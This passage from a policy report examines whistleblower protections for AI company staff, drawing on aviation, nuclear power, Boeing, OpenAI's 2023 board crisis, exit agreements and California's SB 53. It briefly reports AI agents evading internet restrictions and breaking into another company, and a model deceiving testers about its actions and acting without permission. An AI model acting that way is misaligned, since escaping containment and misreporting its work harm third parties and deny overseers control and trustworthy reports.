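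Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive their reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure.

Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can send NASA a report form by post or online. NASA staff screen it first. They leave the names on reports of crimes, which they send to the Justice Department and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which they send to the FAA and the national accident investigators. NASA asks people not to use the system to report either.

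All other reports carry the sender's name on a detachable strip. NASA can use the strip to ask the sender questions, then stamps it with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and quickly pass urgent hazards to the FAA and others who need to know. NASA also publishes findings from the reports for the whole industry. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

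The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, apart from information about crimes and accidents. It can still learn about a pilot's mistake from another source and find that the pilot broke a rule. However, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of the following are true:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot lacked the necessary competence.
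3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law or regulations in the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline, so people who make honest mistakes have a selfish reason to report them quickly. Under a similar scheme, the two colleagues who approved the leaky sandbox could avoid punishment by reporting their oversight, but someone who deliberately skipped a check could not. The scheme offers less to the engineer, who has broken no rule and mainly needs protection from an annoyed manager. The FAA's waiver covers only its own penalties and does not bind an employer.

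### Nuclear power's protection for people who object

The NRC's rules directly address retaliation by employers, and they protect workers even if they raise a concern only inside the company. *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* records that a company disputed that protection in the 1980s and the agency rejected its argument.

The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) describes how a plant should handle a concern. Workers can go to a supervisor, or to a separate programme if they would rather avoid their managers. Managers rank concerns by their importance to safety, reply promptly and, ideally, offer an appeal. Workers may contact the NRC at any time, but it normally expects them to tell their employer too, because the employer can usually fix the problem faster.

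Under the guidance, senior managers check several things before an employer dismisses or demotes someone. They ask whether the person has raised a concern, whether the company knows about it, and whether there is evidence that it led to the proposed action. They also check whether the supervisor is rushing unnecessarily and whether the view of the person's performance has suddenly changed from earlier reviews.

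Even if the action is justified, other workers may see it as retaliation. The company can delay it for further investigation, or explain the decision to staff as far as privacy allows. The 1996 policy statement also suggests a holding period, in which the worker keeps their pay and benefits until the dispute is resolved. Companies can still discipline or dismiss a person who raises concerns if they have legitimate reasons, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), but the NRC can fine a company or revoke its licence for retaliation. The agency can also act against the manager responsible, according to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*.

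One case shows how the NRC tries to limit the chilling effect. A contractor for the utility PSEG fired Robert Scull, a security manager at a nuclear site, after he raised concerns about staffing. A jury awarded him $400,000. Utility Dive reported that the NRC held PSEG responsible for its contractor's decision and gave it 30 days to explain how it would keep the firing from discouraging other workers from raising concerns.

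Enforcement can also fail. In 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cited the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility, for four violations of the rule against retaliation. A licensing board rejected three of them, and the NRC then dropped the whole case, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021), an account by the utility's lawyers.

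The nuclear guidance rests on weaker evidence than its detail suggests. The NRC based it on inspections of troubled plants, reviews of successful programmes and discussions with people in the industry, not on experiments. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the ban on retaliation. Nine years after its policy statement, the NRC was still finding weaknesses at every type of facility it regulates.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

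Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

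The committee also described a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Thirty-nine percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned of a different danger. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were harming quality, and recommended shutting down the production line. Boeing kept it running. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, and in February 2019 to the board, but the factory kept working. Ethiopian investigators later linked a production fault to the second crash, but US investigators disagreed, so it is unclear whether stopping the line would have saved anyone.

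Shareholders sued the directors. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed on allegations that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Boeing created a board safety committee in 2019 and expanded its internal reporting system. Yet in February 2024, about five years after the second crash, an expert panel appointed by the FAA found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Employees also doubted that the reporting system would protect them from retaliation.

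### What an AI company could copy

| Practice | What a company can do alone | What needs an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency for honest errors | Promise not to discipline people who report their own mistakes quickly | A regulator has to waive legal penalties |
| Removing names from reports | Have a separate office do it before managers read them | An independent recipient is more credible |
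| Checking dismissals for retaliation | Require a senior review and keep paying the person meanwhile | A regulator can investigate whether the review was honest |
| Sharing near misses | Publish reports on its own incidents | Rivals need a neutral place to pool theirs |
| Punishing retaliation | Discipline the manager | A regulator can punish the company |

Removing names from reports would protect employees less at an AI company than it protects pilots in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among a great many, but only five people at an AI company might know about a particular sandbox.

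A shared industry body could receive reports from several companies, which would make each reporter harder to identify. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for AI safety by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That body could collect near-miss reports, as NASA does for aviation, if its members agreed to share them, but employees may be reluctant to trust a body their employers founded.

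### Who can act at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, but its Safety and Security Committee has more power. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee with authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its release to customers. The advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, with oversight from the board committee. That wording leaves open which decisions the directors see.

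Anthropic's board can overrule executives, including the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. It might therefore replace directors who repeatedly ignored warnings, but it could not do so in time to stop a test planned for the next morning.

All these people depend on what others tell them. Boeing's directors could have known more if they had asked for regular safety reports, but management can leave important disagreements out of the reports it writes. In 2024 Anthropic described a partial remedy. A team whose job was to challenge the company's safety work had argued that its tests of the model Claude 3 Opus might have underestimated what the model could do, and the directors received these criticisms alongside the test results. The remedy was partial because management still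 chose to set up the team.

Company staff also write the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires, so those reports could leave out disagreements. Employees can still write to directors themselves. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI directors a memo about security before the company dismissed him.

Directors could get more unfiltered information by regularly meeting safety staff without executives present and by interviewing people who are leaving. The NRC's guidance recommends exit interviews because they can bring out concerns that people were not comfortable raising while employed. OpenAI's safety committee would have benefited from hearing Robinson's complaints about the company's pace before they appeared in The Atlantic.

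### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Senior staff had helped bring about the dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he acknowledged that some of his claims were second-hand.

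Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that two executives had described their experiences with Altman to the board in October 2023 and feared retaliation. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman and Toner already had a difficult relationship. According to Fortune (2024), he had berated her for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

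Altman returned within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever and Murati, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The directors had given staff almost no details to justify the dismissal. It also put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted to dismiss Altman, left the board.

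The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed Altman's dismissal through dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

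The finding about product safety does not fully contradict Toner, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive partly over what he tells them about safety approvals without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Without the full report, outsiders can't determine how much the safety claims mattered.

OpenAI's staff could draw mixed lessons from the crisis. Executives had reached the board without Altman's knowledge, and the directors had believed them enough to act. But three of the four directors who acted soon lost their seats, while Altman regained his in March. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and Murati that September. There is no public evidence that OpenAI forced either of them out, but an employee could still reasonably conclude that complaining to the board about Altman was dangerous and unlikely to work.

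The outcome might have been different if OpenAI's directors had commissioned an inquiry before removing Altman. They could have tested Sutskever's second-hand claims and given employees reasons for their decision. But Altman might have found out and rallied support before the inquiry finished. After the review, OpenAI's new board adopted an anonymous whistleblower hotline, but a board still depends on employees and investors to accept its decisions.

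### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its models several times in 2026. Staff warnings are known to have contributed to only one of these decisions.

| Announced | Decision | Stated reason | Known role of staff warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slow development of the Astra model | Internal tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities | None beyond the test results |
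| 18 August | Disclose a two-week pause in some training and keep the largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests | None mentioned |
| Late September | Pause training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | An agent evaded its internet restrictions | None known, though a reviewer acknowledged an alert |
| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | Researchers raised concerns during testing |

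Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. A written rule like this can make an individual warning less necessary, because the people who run the tests don't have to persuade anyone that a bad result should have consequences.

According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the pause disclosed on 18 August was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The risk of losing staff may also have influenced the decision. Several people in senior safety and ethics roles had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without the pause. His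 argument matches Hirschman's point that exit makes voice more effective, but Freedman is an outsider, and OpenAI did not give retention as a reason.

Anthropic took the opposite position in the same week, saying that its most capable models did not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Without knowing what Anthropic's researchers thought, outsiders can't tell whether this position reflected better safeguards or weaker internal opposition.

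OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of leaders acting on researchers' warnings. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns behind the delay. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi, tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

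However, these researchers had test results, and raising such concerns was part of their job. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The delay was also relatively easy to accept, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. The engineer who suspects a problem with a sandbox but has no test results can't assume that leaders would respond the same way.

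OpenAI's August changes also addressed the poor monitoring that two employees had emailed executives about months before the Hugging Face attack. The company acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools, and it made such monitoring compulsory for its more capable models. Its announcement attributed the changes to the attack and the Astra tests, and did not mention the two employees. Their colleagues could see that the company now agreed with them, but it had done so only after the agents had broken into another company.

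## Confidentiality terms, non-disparagement clauses and equity

An employee who has warned managers and executives without result may decide to leave and speak from outside the company. What they can say then depends partly on the contract they signed when they joined and another the company gives them when they leave.

When employees join a company, they usually sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to share the company's non-public information, even after they leave. When they leave, they may get a separation agreement, in which they typically give up the right to sue in return for a benefit such as a few months' pay. This agreement may include a non-disparagement clause, and either contract may have an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

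Confidentiality terms cover only what an employee learned in private, but a non-disparagement clause can cover opinions about public facts. Whistleblower Network News quotes an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which a former OpenAI employee breaks the non-disparagement agreement by telling a friend that the company's latest published paper was low-quality.

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay as equity, which vests in stages, with a further part earned after each period of work. Someone who leaves normally keeps the vested part and loses the rest. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because they have no open market. Employees may wait years for a tender offer, in which investors buy their shares, and the company can decide who takes part.

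Together these terms can silence someone even if none of them forbids a report. Suppose the engineer with the leaky sandbox has resigned and wants to tell a regulator about it. The contracts don't mention regulators, but the confidentiality agreement covers the sandbox's configuration, and the engineer can't tell whether a report would breach the agreement. If the separation agreement is secret too, the engineer can't ask former colleagues how they read theirs. A dispute would go to private arbitration, so the engineer can learn little from earlier cases. The engineer would also need to sell shares to pay for a lawyer, and the company controls those sales. Some statutes void contract terms that block reports to the authorities, but the engineer would have to know that and be sure enough of it to risk $2 million.

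### OpenAI's exit agreements

Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 online post. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later acknowledged that a provision threatening departing employees' equity had been in place since 2019.

Vox obtained incorporation documents that Altman had signed on 10 April 2023 for the company that held OpenAI's equity. Under their terms, former employees who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its discretion and choose who took part in tender offers.

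In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to read them, and OpenAI refused. Another asked for two more weeks and got a reminder that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". A third found a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then sent him papers that instead threatened to bar him from selling his shares in any future tender offer.

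Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. TIME valued the equity he risked losing at about $2 million, slightly more than the New York Times did, because shares without a market price are hard to value exactly. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets.

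The terms became public on 17 May, when *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that they lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. The next day Altman apologised for the equity provision and said he had not known about it. Kwon told employees that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

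On 22 May Vox published documents with Altman's and Kwon's signatures. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing staff to sign the release within 60 days to keep their equity. Altman may not have noticed the relevant clauses in the incorporation documents he signed, but in that case he approved severe powers over former employees without checking them.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. OpenAI also said that it had not cancelled and would not cancel former employees' vested equity, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By that account, Kokotajlo kept his shares.

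OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's vested equity may well be true, but Vox found that the threat was enough to make most former employees give in. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements, including some who had moved to government AI safety institutes or organisations that evaluate AI models. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly reported being released from theirs, though others may have been released without reporting it. One former employee explained in the comments that the release email covered the promise not to criticise the company but not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they had asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it.

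The clause may also have restrained people less than its wording suggests. A former employee who had moved to METR, the outside evaluator, wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought ordinary confidentiality agreements and informal penalties, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate, discouraged more safety criticism than the clause did. This is one person's experience, and they had already sold their shares. But it suggests that many insiders would stay silent even without non-disparagement clauses, because their most useful criticism usually rests on private information.

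In June 2024 OpenAI gave current and former employees equal terms for selling shares, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). In at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million, CNBC reported. Fortune (2024) noted that earlier offers had also penalised former staff who joined competitors. When Vox had asked about exclusions, before the change, OpenAI answered that former employees could historically sell "at the same price", which did not address how much they could sell.

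### The complaint to the SEC

By July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. A letter of 1 July on their behalf asked the SEC's chair to enforce the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

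The letter alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to give up their right to whistleblower awards. If that was accurate, the contracts discouraged public criticism and also interfered with reporting to the government, which is supposed to remain an option when a company won't listen. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

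Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. The complaint has no publicly known outcome. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence could mean that it rejected the allegations, is still examining them or never opened a case.

### Severance terms at Anthropic

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in an online discussion in 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity, so someone who refused to sign a severance agreement would lose the severance payment but keep the shares they had already earned.

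McCandlish said that Anthropic was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed such a clause could now disclose it, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". Another participant objected that the agreements they had seen clearly forbade any mention of the clause.

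Letting former employees mention the agreements was useful because outsiders could then ask those who stayed silent whether a contract was the reason. Still, a promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than deleting the clause. A cautious person would want the promise in writing, with a definition of what counts as a safety concern.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

A case at Meta, unrelated to AI safety, shows what enforcement can look like. Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until Meta fired her in August 2017. She says she was gathering evidence for a complaint about an executive's behaviour. According to KQED, Meta says that it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation found her harassment allegations unfounded.

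She then signed a severance agreement with an arbitration clause and a ban on "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta. Meta's lawyers point out that she accepted $780,000 (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). She alleges in her lawsuit that Meta required her to sign before she could claim more than $300,000 in expenses it had already approved (*SWW Complaint*, 2026).

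In March 2025 she was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir critical of Meta. Meta went to an emergency arbitrator, who ruled without hearing from her that Meta would probably win and barred her from promoting the book. PPC Land reported that, according to her complaint, Meta had sent notice of the proceedings to an email address she hadn't used in years. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged violation, so sixteen violations would cost her more than the whole payout.

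She sued in June 2026 to have the order lifted. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in September that she had waived her right to challenge it in court by taking part in the arbitration for more than a year. The full arbitration hearing was due in October. By then the temporary order had restricted her for about nineteen months. She says Meta and the arbitrator interpret promotion so broadly that almost any public appearance about the technology business could count. CzechCrunch's *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga* describes how she sat through a panel discussion at a literary festival in May without speaking.

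Meta can reasonably argue that she took the money and broke the agreement. But the case shows a disadvantage of arbitration for whistleblowers, because a private decision based on one side's evidence can silence someone for much longer than a safety warning stays useful.

### What leaving would cost the engineer

Suppose the engineer works at a private company with OpenAI's terms from before May 2024 and holds $3 million of equity. The engineer can sell $500,000 of vested shares in a tender offer that is now open. Another $1.5 million has vested, but the engineer can't sell it until the company arranges a new offer. The last $1 million will vest over the next two years. The table assumes that the engineer sells the $500,000 before leaving.

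| Choice or event | $1.5 million vested but unsellable | $1 million unvested | Free to criticise afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign and sign | Keeps it | Loses it | No |
| Resign and refuse to sign | May lose it or be unable to sell | Loses it | Yes, but not to reveal secrets |
| Dismissal, then signing | May still lose it | Loses it | No |
| Dismissal, then refusing to sign | May lose it or be unable to sell | Loses it | Yes, but not to reveal secrets |

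If the engineer resigns and puts the chance of cancellation after a refusal at 20%, refusing to sign has an expected cost of 0.2 × $1.5 million, or $300,000. The company could also let the engineer keep the shares but exclude the engineer from tender offers, and truthfully say that it had taken nothing. If the engineer expects a stock-market listing in five years and discounts future money by 15% a year, having to wait reduces the value of the shares to the engineer from $1.5 million to about $750,000.

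That calculation assumes a constant share price. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $80 billion in May 2024 to $852 billion in March 2026, so a former employee shut out of the tender offers might have ended up richer by waiting. But nobody could have counted on that in 2024, and a person who needs to pay a lawyer may not be able to wait.

OpenAI's May 2024 promise ended the threat to cancel the $1.5 million, but it did not guarantee that someone who refused to sign could take part in tender offers. OpenAI did not address that until June, when it gave current and former employees equal terms in share sales. The engineer still loses the $1 million of unvested equity, whatever they say or sign. Everyone who leaves bears that loss, so it isn't a penalty for criticism, and another company may offer new equity to replace it. But it gives current employees a strong reason to avoid dismissal, and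 changes to exit agreements don't affect it.

When an employee leaves can affect their financial stake in the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety in September 2026, after four months there. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his equity would have started to vest after six months. He said he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, although he still held shares in OpenAI, his former employer.

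### Share sales and listings in 2026

Recent share sales have made some employees much less dependent on their companies, because people who have already sold their shares have less to fear from a company's control over later sales. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, an average of roughly $11 million each, according to Allocations. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's tender offer in April 2026 also included former employees, who could sell at $25.91 a share.

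Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at $83 a share. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the annual results. An engineer with $2 million of vested shares could sell $200,000 at once and $700,000 after the results, but would have to wait to sell the remaining $1.1 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explained that the schedule also covers former employees, so people can resign without necessarily losing access to buyers. Once the restrictions end, shareholders can sell on the open market without an invitation from the company.

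However, most Anthropic employees will have to arrange later sales in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These employees can't quickly sell their shares after discovering a danger and then speak out. The rule may also help with internal warnings. Employees of a listed company might trade on bad news, and fixed sales plans make it safer for the company to share such news with them.

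The listing also increased the amount employees could lose by leaving early. On 30 September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $46 billion had not yet vested. Criticism can now also directly affect colleagues' wealth, since a 1% fall in the share price would cost option holders more than $1 billion. This gives employees who already feared being seen as troublemakers another reason to keep quiet.

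### Protecting secrets without blocking warnings

AI companies need confidentiality agreements to protect their training methods and the security of their models. Some technical details are also dangerous no matter who has them, such as a technique for getting a model to explain how to make a virus more infectious.

Non-disparagement clauses add no protection for confidential information, which the confidentiality agreement already covers. They make more sense in settling a personal dispute, where an employee accused of misconduct may want the company's silence as much as the company wants theirs. Even then, the clause doesn't need to cover safety concerns.

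A carve-out is an exception written into a contract. One that protected both secrets and warnings might read:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents a current or former worker from reporting a good-faith safety concern to a government agency, a director, a lawyer or an approved independent evaluator. The worker does not need to notify the company or get its consent. The worker may share the confidential information needed to explain the concern, but may share model weights, source code or instructions for causing harm only through a secure channel that the recipient provides. The company will not cancel the worker's equity or restrict its sale because of such a report.

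The words "good-faith safety concern" matter because the danger may not break any law. The second sentence prevents the company from learning about a report before the regulator does. The limit on technical material keeps the most valuable and dangerous information, such as weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), out of ordinary email. The last sentence has to mention sales of equity as well as cancellation, or the company could repeat OpenAI's threat to the employee who found a lawyer. The same exception should appear in the separation agreement and apply in arbitration, since a later contract might otherwise override it.

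Under this wording, the engineer could tell an evaluator that the sandbox had an open connection and that the manager knew about it. The engineer could also send the configuration through the evaluator's secure system, but could not give it to a newspaper. The "Right to Warn" signers wanted protection for public disclosure if other routes failed. A company could add this protection for non-technical facts, such as the fact that a required test never took place.

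The former employee at METR supported another idea, in which a company would mark some of its public promises as open to challenge by staff. If it promised to pause development at a certain level of capability, employees could anonymously attach a public caveat or contradiction. They could warn that the company was breaking the promise without releasing a secret document, although readers could not easily check who was right.

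## What whistleblower law protects

A carve-out helps employees only if their company agrees to write one. A statute can protect them without the company's agreement, but most American whistleblower statutes offer little protection to an engineer who reports a leaky sandbox, because it may pose a serious danger without breaking any law.

Any whistleblower law has to answer five questions:

1. Whom does it protect? Some laws cover only current employees, while others add former employees, contractors or job applicants.
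2. What may people report? Nearly every law covers breaches of the law, but few cover a danger that breaks none.
3. Who may receive the report? The usual recipients are regulators, law enforcement and managers, and only rarely journalists.
4. How sure must the person be? Most laws ask for a reasonable belief, so people who turn out to be wrong keep their protection if someone with the same information could sensibly have agreed with them.
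5. What can a person who suffers retaliation win, and who has to prove why the company acted?

The rule on proof matters because an employer can usually offer another reason for a dismissal. Under many whistleblower laws, the employee must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. If a jury thought there was a 60% chance that a company would have dismissed an engineer who reported a concern anyway, the engineer should win under this rule, but would lose if the company only had to show that its explanation was more likely than not.

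### The American patchwork

No single federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a warning about an AI model usually doesn't qualify.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) considered California's general labour law the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report it to a government agency, a boss, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct it. The law therefore covers purely internal reports, but not reports of dangers that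 employees have no reason to believe are illegal.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with an imaginary company whose new model can, with some manipulation, carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. It then fires an employee who confidentially told a government agency. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in mid-2025, it was doubtful whether this employee would have had any legal recourse. SB 53 has since made some false statements about AI risk unlawful, but releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation.

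Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. This act too covers internal reports. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should have brought its employees under the act. It would help the engineer only if the open connection meant the company had told investors something false, for example that its test environments were sealed.

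Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, employees can go straight to federal court and win double back pay, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires a complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days. But Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, because the statute defines a whistleblower that way. The Supreme Court confirmed this unanimously in 2018 in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, said it had fired him shortly after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, so Dodd-Frank did not protect him, and he had missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline.

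The ruling gives more protection to employees who report to the SEC, which is what companies least want them to do. An employee who follows company policy and tells only a manager has the weaker of the two protections, but has both if they also write to the SEC that day.

SEC Rule 21F-17 also forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact the agency about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule even if the threat silences nobody. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of nobody the form had silenced. The rule also applies to private companies, so the whistleblowers who objected to OpenAI's contracts in 2024 could take their complaint to the SEC. It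 does not protect a person who wants to warn a different agency about a problem with a sandbox.

Several frontier AI companies sell to the government, so the statute that protects government contractors' employees when they report threats to public safety may fill part of the gap. It is unclear whether it would protect an employee whose warning was unrelated to the government's contract.

### What SB 53 adds

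SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53's special protections are for a "covered employee", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone whose job is testing dangerous models is almost certainly covered. It is less clear whether the definition includes an engineer who sets up tests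 and happens to notice an open connection. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered.

Covered employees can report two things. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does at least one of the following:

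- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An agent that escaped through the update service and hacked another company would be the kind of incident the law covers, but the engineer expected an escape to do $50 million of damage, a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold. The threshold applies to the size of the possible disaster, not the average harm. A one-in-fifty chance of $50 million of damage and a one-in-2,000 chance of $2 billion both average $1 million, but only a warning about the $2 billion disaster could qualify for protection, and only if a court considered a one-in-2,000 risk material. A fall in the value of the company's shares doesn't count towards the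 threshold.

Covered employees can also report a violation of the act itself, however small the danger. This may be the more useful protection, because the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that skips a containment check required by its framework now breaks California law, though this could be legal before 2026. SB 53 also preserves the right of employees outside its narrow definition, such as accountants and network technicians, to report such a violation with protection under the general labour law.

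The company still writes the framework, and vaguer promises reduce what its employees can report as a breach. SB 53 requires the framework to cover the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight, but a company could promise "appropriate containment" instead of promising to close every outside connection. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

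Covered employees may take either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside evaluators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public.

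SB 53 gives large developers several duties towards these employees:

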